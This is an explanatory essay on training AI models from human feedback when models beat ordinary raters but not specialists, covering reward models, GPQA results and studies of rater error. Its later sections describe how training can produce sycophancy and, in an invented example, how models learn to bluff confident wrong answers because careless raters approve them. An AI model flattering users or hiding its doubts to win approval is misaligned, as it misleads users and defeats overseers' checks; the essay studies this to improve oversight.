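# Human feedback on AI models that outperform ordinary raters but not specialists

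## Feedback training and the range between ordinary raters and specialists

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities they cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or good medical advice. They show people samples of the model's output, record which samples people prefer, and adjust the model to produce more like them.

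Training on human feedback assumes that the judges can tell a better output from a worse one. That assumption is fairly safe for a polite email, but less safe when the model answers questions in organic chemistry or tax law and is right more often than the judge would be. Many of the judges are *ordinary raters*, meaning paid annotators or users without training in the relevant field. A *specialist* has professional or research training in that field. On many tasks, models have overtaken ordinary raters while specialists could still find the models' mistakes. This matters for training because raters' choices are used to change the model.

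### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Feedback training starts with a prompt, such as a question about why bread rises. The model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater marks the better one. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. Rating interfaces vary. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no option for a tie. To train the reward model, though, developers commonly keep only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly.

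The label is relative, and Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Even when both answers are wrong, a careful label still carries information because it records which is less wrong.

Raters can judge only a small sample of what a model might write, so developers train another model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for ranking things by paired comparison:

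P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the reward model gives A a 2 and B a 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose A. It predicts an even split when the rewards are equal, and about 95 in 100 choosing A when A's reward is higher by 3.

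Training uses the formula in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and finding rewards that fit them. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. An algorithm then adjusts the rewards to reduce the total penalty. Votes for A widen the gap between the rewards and votes for B narrow it, until the predicted share of votes matches the actual share. If 73 in 100 raters prefer A, the gap settles at about 1.

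The formula has no term for whether A is true. If 73 raters in 100 prefer a wrong answer, it gets the higher reward, by the same margin as if it were right.

The *policy* is the model the developers want to improve. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person needs to read these answers. People are needed again in the next round because, according to Lambert, labels work best when raters compare outputs from the current family of models rather than an older or unrelated one. Meta collected preference data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. A vendor might deliver a smaller order of around $500,000 in weekly batches over about six weeks.

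This has an awkward consequence. Raters always face recent outputs, so every successful round of training makes their own job harder.

### Three accuracies on one task

Take a task whose answers are right or wrong, and for which there is a *gold label*, an answer that careful specialists, tests or known facts have established and that everyone treats as correct. Measure three accuracies on it: o for ordinary raters, m for the model and s for specialists. The model is in the *intermediate range* on that task when

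o < m < s.

Whether a rater is more or less accurate than the model matters when the two disagree. Suppose an ordinary rater gets 60 of 100 questions right and the model gets 70. The questions both get right count equally toward each score, so however their mistakes overlap, the questions only the model gets right outnumber those only the rater gets right by exactly ten. So if the rater overrules the model at every disagreement, the number of correct answers falls from 70 to 60. A specialist who gets 85 right would instead raise it to 85.

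When a model is less accurate than ordinary raters, almost anyone the developer hires can correct it cheaply. When it is more accurate than specialists, nobody can correct it reliably by looking at its answers, and the developer needs some other check, such as an experiment or a computer program. Inside the range between the two, specialists can still correct the model, but they are few and their time is expensive. The range is also convenient for research, because specialists can check the results of any new way of supervising a model. This is partly why Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers test AI assistance for ordinary raters there.

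A model is in the intermediate range only for a particular task, because the three accuracies are specific to a task. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 96.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions; 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, where graders score replies to clinicians against criteria that physicians wrote; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating business workflows. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the same model passes 4.8% of attempts at professional tax work, and the best model passes 10.8%. The standard is severe, since an attempt passes only if it meets a 95% threshold on a list of criteria. Surge AI also sells training data, so it has some interest in tests that models fail.

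These percentages make it very unlikely that one model compares with people in the same way on every task. Placing the model in or out of the range would also require ordinary raters' and specialists' scores on the same tasks under the same conditions. The time and tools that raters get are part of the task, because a rater with half an hour and a search engine has a different accuracy from the same rater with two minutes and no search engine.

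### Judging and producing

So far, "accuracy" has covered both producing a right answer and recognising one. A person may be able to recognise a right answer without being able to produce it. Feedback training draws on recognition, and one of the core intuitions behind the method, according to Lambert, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Checking an answer is often clearly easier than producing one. One of the textbook's examples is a prompt for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. Anyone who can read can check that constraint, though writing the poem takes a little wit. For a much more extreme case in mathematics, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve when Epoch AI, a research group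 that tracks AI progress, assembled it. The problems were chosen so that a program can reliably check any proposed solution. On a task like that, feedback is still available after the model passes the specialists.

Other tasks have no such shortcut. A wrong diagnosis can read as well as a right one, and a reader cannot tell from a legal memo alone whether the cases it cites support it. The reader has to find and understand the cases, which is a large part of the work of writing the memo.

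So for feedback the accuracy to measure is how well a rater sorts right outputs from wrong ones. Where judging is much easier than producing, ordinary raters stay useful long after the model has beaten them at the task itself, and comparing exam scores will place the start of the intermediate range too early. Raters' preferences alone do not measure this accuracy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that human trainers comparing anonymised answers from two OpenAI models, o1-preview and the older GPT-4o, preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics but not in some natural-language tasks. Checking whether the trainers had spotted the correct answers would require gold labels, which may not exist for matters of taste.

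### A worked example: the GPQA science questions

David Rein and seven colleagues published GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", in November 2023. According to the benchmark catalogue LabIndex, they wanted to enable experiments on how people can supervise AI that may surpass human expertise. For that they needed questions with known answers that clever outsiders could not work out.

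They hired people who held or were working towards PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write four-option multiple-choice questions in their own specialities and explain each right answer. Another specialist in the same field attempted each question and criticised it. The writer revised the question, and a further specialist attempted the new version. Then people with comparable training in a different field attempted it, and they could search the web as much as they liked.

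Specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified afterwards. According to Steel.dev, which keeps a public leaderboard for the test, the skilled non-specialists spent more than 30 minutes on a question but got just 34% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

The non-specialists scored low even though they only had to recognise the right answer, not produce it. A rough calculation converts their score into the accuracy of preference labels in feedback training. If a person either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the four options, a score of 34% means knowing 12% of the answers, since 12 plus a quarter of the remaining 88 makes 34. Shown one right and one wrong answer, that person would pick the right one about 56% of the time (the 12% they know plus half of the rest), which is not much better than a coin toss. By the same arithmetic, a specialist would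 pick the right one about 77% of the time. Real raters do not simply know or guess, and a model's written argument could push them either way. The non-specialists also had graduate training and plenty of time, so typical annotators would probably have done worse.

Models had already passed the non-specialists when the test appeared. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, scored 39% at best, according to Steel.dev. That was five points above the non-specialists and 26 below the specialists, near the bottom of the range between the two groups.

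When models passed the specialists depends on which specialists are counted. Most later results come from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that Rein and colleagues selected because specialists tended to get them right and most non-specialists got them wrong. The PhD-level experts OpenAI recruited to answer these questions scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* report excerpted by Human Progress. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o1 had scored 77.3% with a single try at each question, and 78.0% when the most common of 64 answers was used. GPT-4o scored 50.6% on a single try. OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat human experts on the test, but added that this did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

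The original specialist checkers did better than OpenAI's recruits, though, scoring 81.3% on the Diamond questions, according to LabIndex. OpenAI's o1 fell short of that score, and models first passed it in 2025. OpenAI's o3 reached 83.4% at its high setting. In Epoch AI's own test runs, GPT-5 scored 84.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.8%, both within two standard errors of the checkers' score, while Grok 4 exceeded it by a wider margin with 87.0%.

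The lower mark is probably fairer. Questions entered the Diamond set partly because the original checkers had answered them well, which inflates the checkers' score. OpenAI's recruits had no such advantage. By the lower mark, the intermediate range for these questions lasted 18 months, from the release of GPT-4 to that of o1. By the higher mark, it lasted a little over two years.

Even within this one test, the overall score hides differences between fields. On a single try, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI did not break down its experts' score by field, so these figures don't show exactly how o1 compared with the experts in each science. But o1 may well have been far better than the physicists while still making mistakes the chemists could correct. If so, a developer who looked only at the overall score would have stopped asking the chemists too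 early.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the Diamond questions, 96.3%, in the independent tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. That page also lists a specialist accuracy of 65%, but that figure is for the larger set of questions. Evaluators have mostly stopped using the test to tell leading models apart. Epoch AI called it "clearly saturated" in May 2026, and Vals AI had archived it by September (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

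With a score of 96.3%, the model differs from the answer key on about seven of the 198 questions. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid, so some of those seven differences may be due to faults in the key. Specialists could once have settled each case with reasonable authority. But the model is now right more often than they are on questions of this kind, so a specialist who disagrees with it has to support that opinion with a derivation or an experiment.

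## What ordinary raters miss in outputs better than their own

Comparing two answers to an everyday question looks much easier than GPQA. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested how well people do this when experimenters have planted mistakes in the answers.

The study used 40 general questions that need no special training, such as how to deal with stress. GPT-4 wrote several versions of each answer: a correct one, others with one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones, and others with spelling mistakes or bad grammar. It wrote each version at about 100 words and again at about 50. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a mixture of yoga and flute-playing called "Floga".

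The ordinary raters were 377 American *crowd workers*, people who do small paid tasks online, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. All had good records there, and they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and a lead of about 174 points equals a reward difference of 1.

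When crowd workers judged only accuracy, their choices gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors a rating of 955. At those ratings, the correct answer would win about 51 of 100 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. When the workers judged which answer was better overall, long answers with several major errors were rated 1025 and short correct ones 970. The long answer with errors would then win about 58 of 100 comparisons, and a reward model trained on those choices would score it higher.

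A second group of raters correctly ranked the short correct answers (1029) above the long ones with major errors (892). Wu and Aji call these raters experts, but they were 20 people with master's degrees, and they judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. Since the questions needed no special knowledge, the graduates probably did better because they read more carefully.

Current models rarely make mistakes as silly as Floga. Their mistakes are harder to spot, so there is little reason to think that ordinary raters now catch more of them.

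### Comparisons since 2025

More recent studies have compared crowd workers with trained judges and AI models on the same material. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three specialists, a varying number of crowd workers and several models answered the same 21 questions about these conversations, such as how far the supporter had validated the other person's emotions. The study measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

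The specialists agreed with one another at a median of 0.58. Agreement with the specialists was 0.60 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.33 for the crowd workers. The crowd workers also gave higher average scores than the specialists on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that specialists judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter was validating the person's emotions or showing understanding. The specialists never disagreed with one another in this way. One supporter had written "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the specialists read as brushing the person off. Of the crowd workers who commented on that line, one agreed with the specialists and the others saw validation, encouragement or understanding.

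The specialists may not have been right. In some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated it. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more closely (a median of 0.33) than the specialists' ratings did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the people seeking support were both being polite, which would inflate both sets of scores. But the specialists were applying theories of good communication, and a developer who mainly wants people to feel supported has some reason to keep asking ordinary people.

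A grammar task leaves less room for that doubt. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and models whether "they" in a Reddit comment was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or a reference to one specific person. Hartmann's own labels were the answer key, and a linguist colleague's labels agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83. Crowd workers scored 68.5% if they had declared a skill in English language and 69.0% if they had not. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes averaged 80.8%, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104). The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one of the 73 people did better, a student who scored 95.7%.

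SummEval, a benchmark published in 2021, has experts' and crowd workers' scores for the same machine-written summaries of articles. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (November 2026), one AI rater's scores correlate at 0.55 with the experts' scores and at 0.04 with the crowd workers'. A panel of three experts predicts the crowd's scores no better, so a weak AI rater does not explain the difference. The crowd's scores depended mainly on which article a summary was about, while the experts' scores also separated the systems that wrote the summaries. Preference labels from raters who mostly react to the topic give almost no information about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026) appears to analyse the same ratings, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.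 It puts the crowd's agreement with the experts at 0.02 for coherence and 0.06 for relevance.

Of these studies, *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) is the closest to ordinary feedback work. In it, 468 crowd workers judged 900 replies from AI assistants. Agreement between a typical worker's scores and the average of the other workers' scores was 0.32, while agreement between the scores of OpenAI's model o3 and the workers' average was 0.58. The researchers also looked at cases where o3 and the workers differed, and tended to side with o3.

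None of these tasks is as technical as a diagnosis, a contract or a large computer program. On those, a lack of knowledge should make ordinary raters miss more.

### What better pay, time and screening can repair

A developer who finds that raters are approving wrong answers can pay them more, give them more time or choose them more carefully. Whether any of this works depends on why the raters approved the wrong answers.

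Missing knowledge is the hardest cause to fix. On GPQA, skilled non-specialists did not score far above guessing, even with plenty of time and a search engine. A short course helps little either. In the empathy study, the crowd workers who had an hour of training agreed with the specialists at only 0.51 on a fairly simple question, whether the supporter had tried to explore the other person's feelings. Pairs of specialists agreed at 0.74 to 0.84.

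Screening can find people who already have the knowledge, but only if it tests for that knowledge. Hartmann's self-declared English experts did no better than anyone else, perhaps because the crowd-work platform's category "English language" did not make clear that it meant linguistics. Screening gets harder as the range of subjects grows. Google's contracted raters check answers in fields as varied as medicine, architecture and astrophysics, according to a *Guardian* report that *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints in part. A general test of diligence would not show that someone is qualified in all of those fields.

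Extra time helps when a rater could find the mistake by looking something up or working it through. Most adults could find out in a minute or two that ten cups of coffee are a poor remedy for stress. Wu and Aji's graduates took about two minutes per pair, while the crowd workers could submit after 20 seconds. Raters often don't have the time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers' conditions, covers time pressure and inadequate training. Raters paid by the item also lose money by checking, so the form of pay can matter as much as the amount.

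Ratings alone often can't show whether raters lacked knowledge or time. *HumanAgencyBench* suggests both as explanations for its workers' scores. A developer can separate the two by giving some raters a search engine and much more time on the same items. If the mistakes remain, the raters probably lack the knowledge.

High pay did not prevent inattention in Hartmann's study. The crowd workers earned £15 an hour, very high for the platform, but some still did worse than chance on items that required them to open the surrounding Reddit thread. Hartmann removed those people and kept the better-scoring half of the rest, which raised the average to 78.5%. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the scores that decided who stayed also went into the new average. The new average was still 16 points below the best model. Screening raters on items with gold labels is worth doing. It would also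 catch a rater like the one who told Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose.

Accuracy rose more, to 86.2%, when Hartmann took the most common answer from the students and the self-declared experts. In the empathy study, though, averaging the crowd workers' scores did not bring them up to the specialists' level. Combining judgments cancels out mistakes that raters make independently, but not mistakes they share.

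If five raters choose independently between two answers and each is right 69% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 82% of the time. Wu and Aji's crowd workers were right only roughly 42% of the time when a short correct answer faced a long one with major errors. At that rate, a majority of five independent raters will be right about 35% of the time, so hiring more raters makes the result worse.

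Length often leads raters to make the same mistakes. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated the long version of every kind of answer above the short one. They also rated fluent long answers with several major errors (1025) slightly above correct long answers with bad grammar (1015). Raters seem to rely on easily visible features when the content is hard to check, and assertive wording can mislead them in a similar way.

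More education does not remove the preference for length. The graduates had it too, although less strongly, and GPT-4 had it most strongly. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, GPT-4's judgements improved, but the crowd workers remained about as undecided as before. Changing what raters see, for instance by showing them two answers of similar length, is probably easier than training them to ignore length.

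### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

Some raters get a chatbot to do the work. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, which uses data from 2023, researchers asked 161 workers on the platform Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts and estimated that about a third of the summaries came from an AI model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate was 27.6% without restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. A softer request, to write the summary "in your own words", made no significant difference.

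Some people hired to train AI also use AI to do the work. Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI, which the rules forbade. One contractor said they saw it "all the time". Researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers have the same problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had run such studies. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 31 of the 44 had taken precautions beforehand. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI on parts of the survey itself.

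In the intermediate range, a rater who asks a chatbot may well give more accurate labels. Even the AI-written summaries from 2023 kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human-written ones, 40% against 31%. But the developer is paying for a check on the model. If the rater consults the same model or a closely related one, that model will probably repeat the mistake in the answer under review, and the rater will accept a wrong output as right, which is a *false approval*. The developer then records an AI-generated label as an independent human judgement.

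Partial reliance has some of the same effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) studied 410 crowd workers. Those who saw AI suggestions moved their labels towards the suggestions and felt more confident, but they didn't work any faster.

Raters who use AI to do their work are harder to catch when they give preference labels than when they write. According to Cox, the people who check OpenAI contractors' work look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick completion. A choice between A and B contains no text to inspect, so the main clue left is speed, which a rater can hide by waiting before clicking.

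*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) instead proposes a statistical test for agreement between raters that a chatbot's labels cannot explain. Two raters who read the answers should sometimes both notice something the chatbot missed, which two raters who copied its labels would not. The test needs no gold labels, and it worked on real datasets. However, it may struggle when the model outperforms ordinary raters but not specialists, because honest ordinary raters then have little to add to the model's labels and could look much like copiers.

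Stopping raters from using chatbots would not close the gap with trained judges either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the researchers disabled copying and pasting for 165 American crowd workers and screened out bots. The workers still agreed less with the studies' human coders than AI models did.

### Ratings with no settled judgement behind them

Sometimes a rater has no view and answers because the form requires it. Survey researchers have known about this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in two collections of human feedback on AI.

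In PRISM, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello", an ordinary greeting and offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A greeting gives raters little to have a preference about. In other cases, raters seem to have formed a view on the spot, depending on what stood out at the time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could strike a reader as balanced one day and evasive the next.

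In PluriHarms, the other collection, people score how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that these swings did not average out across raters, as random ones would with enough raters. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of the same rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. A developer who averages all the raters' scores therefore gets a more permissive standard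 than the consistent raters would set.

The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of requests. That figure may be too high because it may combine two counts from the appendix, which simulates panels of five raters. The verdict changes for 17 requests when only the consistent half of raters votes, and for 11 when only the inconsistent half votes. If the 18.6% includes both, filtering out the inconsistent raters changes the verdict for only about 11% of requests.

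The consistency measure also has a problem, because requests within a theme are not equally harmful. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will vary more than one who condemns the whole theme, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been more discerning. There are also no gold labels for harm, so a changed verdict may not be an improvement.

Screening raters by background would not help much, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Attention checks would not be enough either, because people who passed them were also inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters some items twice, with at least 20 others in between. Repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would cost about $250, though each rater needs 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate of their consistency. If most raters contradict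 themselves on the same item, the developer should rewrite the question or drop it. No one has yet tested whether any of this produces a better reward model.

Showing raters the same items again would also fail to catch some of the most damaging errors, because a rater who always picks the longer answer, right or wrong, is perfectly consistent.

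## Why raters approve confident and flattering answers

Length, confident wording, and agreement with what the user already thinks all sway raters when they find the content hard to check. Confident wording and agreement can both win approval for a wrong answer, but for different reasons.

A rater who can't tell whether a chemistry answer is right may take a confident tone as a sign that it is. Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking *automation bias*. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate on questions it had answered wrongly.

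People like agreement because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an agreeable AI worsens this bias by supplying examples that fit the user's theory instead of examples that test it. If raters reward agreement, training can produce *sycophancy*, in which a model tells people what they want to hear.

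More knowledge should protect a rater against a confident wrong answer. It is less clear that it protects anyone against being agreed with.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is Not Gold Standard*, varied how confident the models sounded while keeping the tasks the same. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told them to write either cautiously, as if they did not know the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if they knew it well. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

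| Tone of the answers | Crowd workers saw a factual error in | The researchers saw one in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but the crowd workers marked assertive answers as wrong less than a third as often as cautious ones. For every 100 answers that the researchers marked as wrong, the crowd workers marked about 57 if the answers were cautious and about 9 if they were assertive. The two groups may not have marked the same answers, so these are not exact detection rates. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

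Hosking and colleagues based each rate on only about 60 answers, so the true difference between cautious and assertive answers could be smaller. They also concede that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. But neither problem could easily explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

The researchers were not specialists in sloe gin or consumer products, so their main advantage over the crowd workers was probably that they took more care. The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p per pair of answers and a median of just over £13 an hour, so they probably spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair. A hurried rater has less reason to check an answer that sounds confident.

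The crowd workers also seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence how they judged the facts. They marked more factual errors in an answer when the researchers paired it with the wrong prompt, although a mismatched prompt does not make a fact false. Overall quality scores from a separate group correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded, though part of that correlation may exist because good answers sound more assured.

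### Stated confidence and trust

Raters may penalise doubt more than they reward emphatic certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters in human preference data marked down phrases that express doubt but did not favour phrases that stress certainty, such as "I'm sure". A reward model showed the same pattern, with average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of almost 6 would mean that the plain answer is preferred to the hedged one nearly every time. When answers came with explicit confidence scores, every reward model tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favoured answers with high scores.

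A model therefore doesn't need to boast. It only has to leave out its doubts.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how people act on such wording. They gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with just the opening words of an AI's reply ("I think it's..."), and had them choose between relying on the reply and looking up the answer. Participants relied heavily on strongly worded replies in all five languages. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers on a broad exam were wrong. Participants were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, whose speakers routinely hedge more, than in English. A developer who wants raters to notice doubt would have to test the wording in each language.

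An AI's stated confidence can have only a small effect on how certain people feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt surer of their decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Whether the AI was right affected their certainty even less.

A conversation can influence people more than wording alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some assistants always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

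When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and assistants with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, although the experiment did not assign tactics at random.

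These conditions resemble the intermediate range. The researchers picked questions that people found hard, and a test group got only 47% right, slightly worse than a coin toss. Raters in ordinary feedback work seldom find out which of their labels were wrong. Developers who already screen raters with gold-labelled items could also show them the correct answers afterwards. The study suggests that this would make raters warier of an unreliable model, though its participants were not tested on preference labels.

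Most people have little to check medical advice against. According to *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, an MIT study found that patients often trusted AI recommendations more than doctors' even when the AI was wrong. An ordinary rater comparing two medical answers is in much the same position as those patients.

Hedges can help people catch mistakes if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people to judge whether an AI had picked the right puzzle piece. When they saw only the AI's usual message, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and an expression of doubt wherever the choice was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

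The researchers could place those hedges well because they knew which choices were wrong. When they instead placed them according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the hedges but made no better decisions. Teaching a model to sound unsure more often will not help raters much unless it sounds unsure about the answers it gets wrong.

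### When bluffing wins approval

An invented example shows how a rater's weakness becomes a model's habit. Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 60% of the time. It can assert its answer or hedge, for instance by adding that it isn't sure. The rater approves every asserted answer that is right and every wrong one whose error they miss.

Suppose a model answers every question confidently and is right 60% of the time. A rater who catches 30% of errors will approve all of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, which is 88% of the total. A rater who catches 90% of errors will approve 64%. If both raters approve hedged answers 70% of the time, training on the first rater's approvals will teach the model to bluff, while training on the second rater's will teach it to hedge.

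In general, if p is the chance that the answer is right and c is the share of errors the rater catches, then

approval of an asserted answer = 1 − c(1 − p).

| Chance the answer is right | Approval if the rater catches 30% of errors | Approval if the rater catches 90% | Approval of a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| 30% | 79% | 37% | 70% |
| 60% | 88% | 64% | 70% |
| 90% | 97% | 91% | 70% |

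With the careful rater, hedging wins more approval than asserting when the answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right, and less approval above that. The model therefore gains approval by tracking how likely its answers are to be right. With the careless rater, asserting never wins less approval than hedging, and even a confident answer that is certainly wrong wins approval 70% of the time.

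The developer could try to correct for this by telling raters to be kinder to hedged answers. If the careless rater approved 90% of them, hedging would again win approval more often than bluffing whenever the model's chance of being right was below two-thirds, as with the careful rater. But the developer would need gold labels to find out what share of errors the rater catches, and that share changes from subject to subject and may also change with tone. If assertive wording makes errors harder to notice, as Hosking and colleagues found, raters will approve bluffs more often than the table shows, and false approvals can grow as training goes on.

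The example assumes that raters either approve an answer or don't, and that they like every hedge equally. Real preference labels come from comparing two answers, and a sensible rater may accept a hedge about a share price but not about the capital of France.

### Ratings of agreeable answers

A person may also approve an answer because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on disputes between people, with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model over eight turns. The AI either endorsed what the person had done or disapproved of it.

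Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing model more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chats, those who had received endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who had received disapproval, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from an AI and not a person, but those replies influenced their judgement just as much.

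The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) came closer by comparing four versions of one OpenAI model: a default version with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

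About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or got its comments on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate either sycophantic version above the default. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants likewise found replies warmest when they were supportive but balanced, and in most conditions less warm once they became fawning. So there seems to be a limit to how much flattery people reward. That limit is not very reassuring, because the default model that Naveed and Fain tested already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. As with hedging, the penalty raters give an unwelcome answer may matter more than any bonus they give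 for excessive flattery.

### Agreement in preference data

People in these experiments mostly rated replies about themselves or about a person they were asked to imagine being. Paid raters often judge answers to a stranger's question, so they have less reason to enjoy an answer that agrees with the asker.

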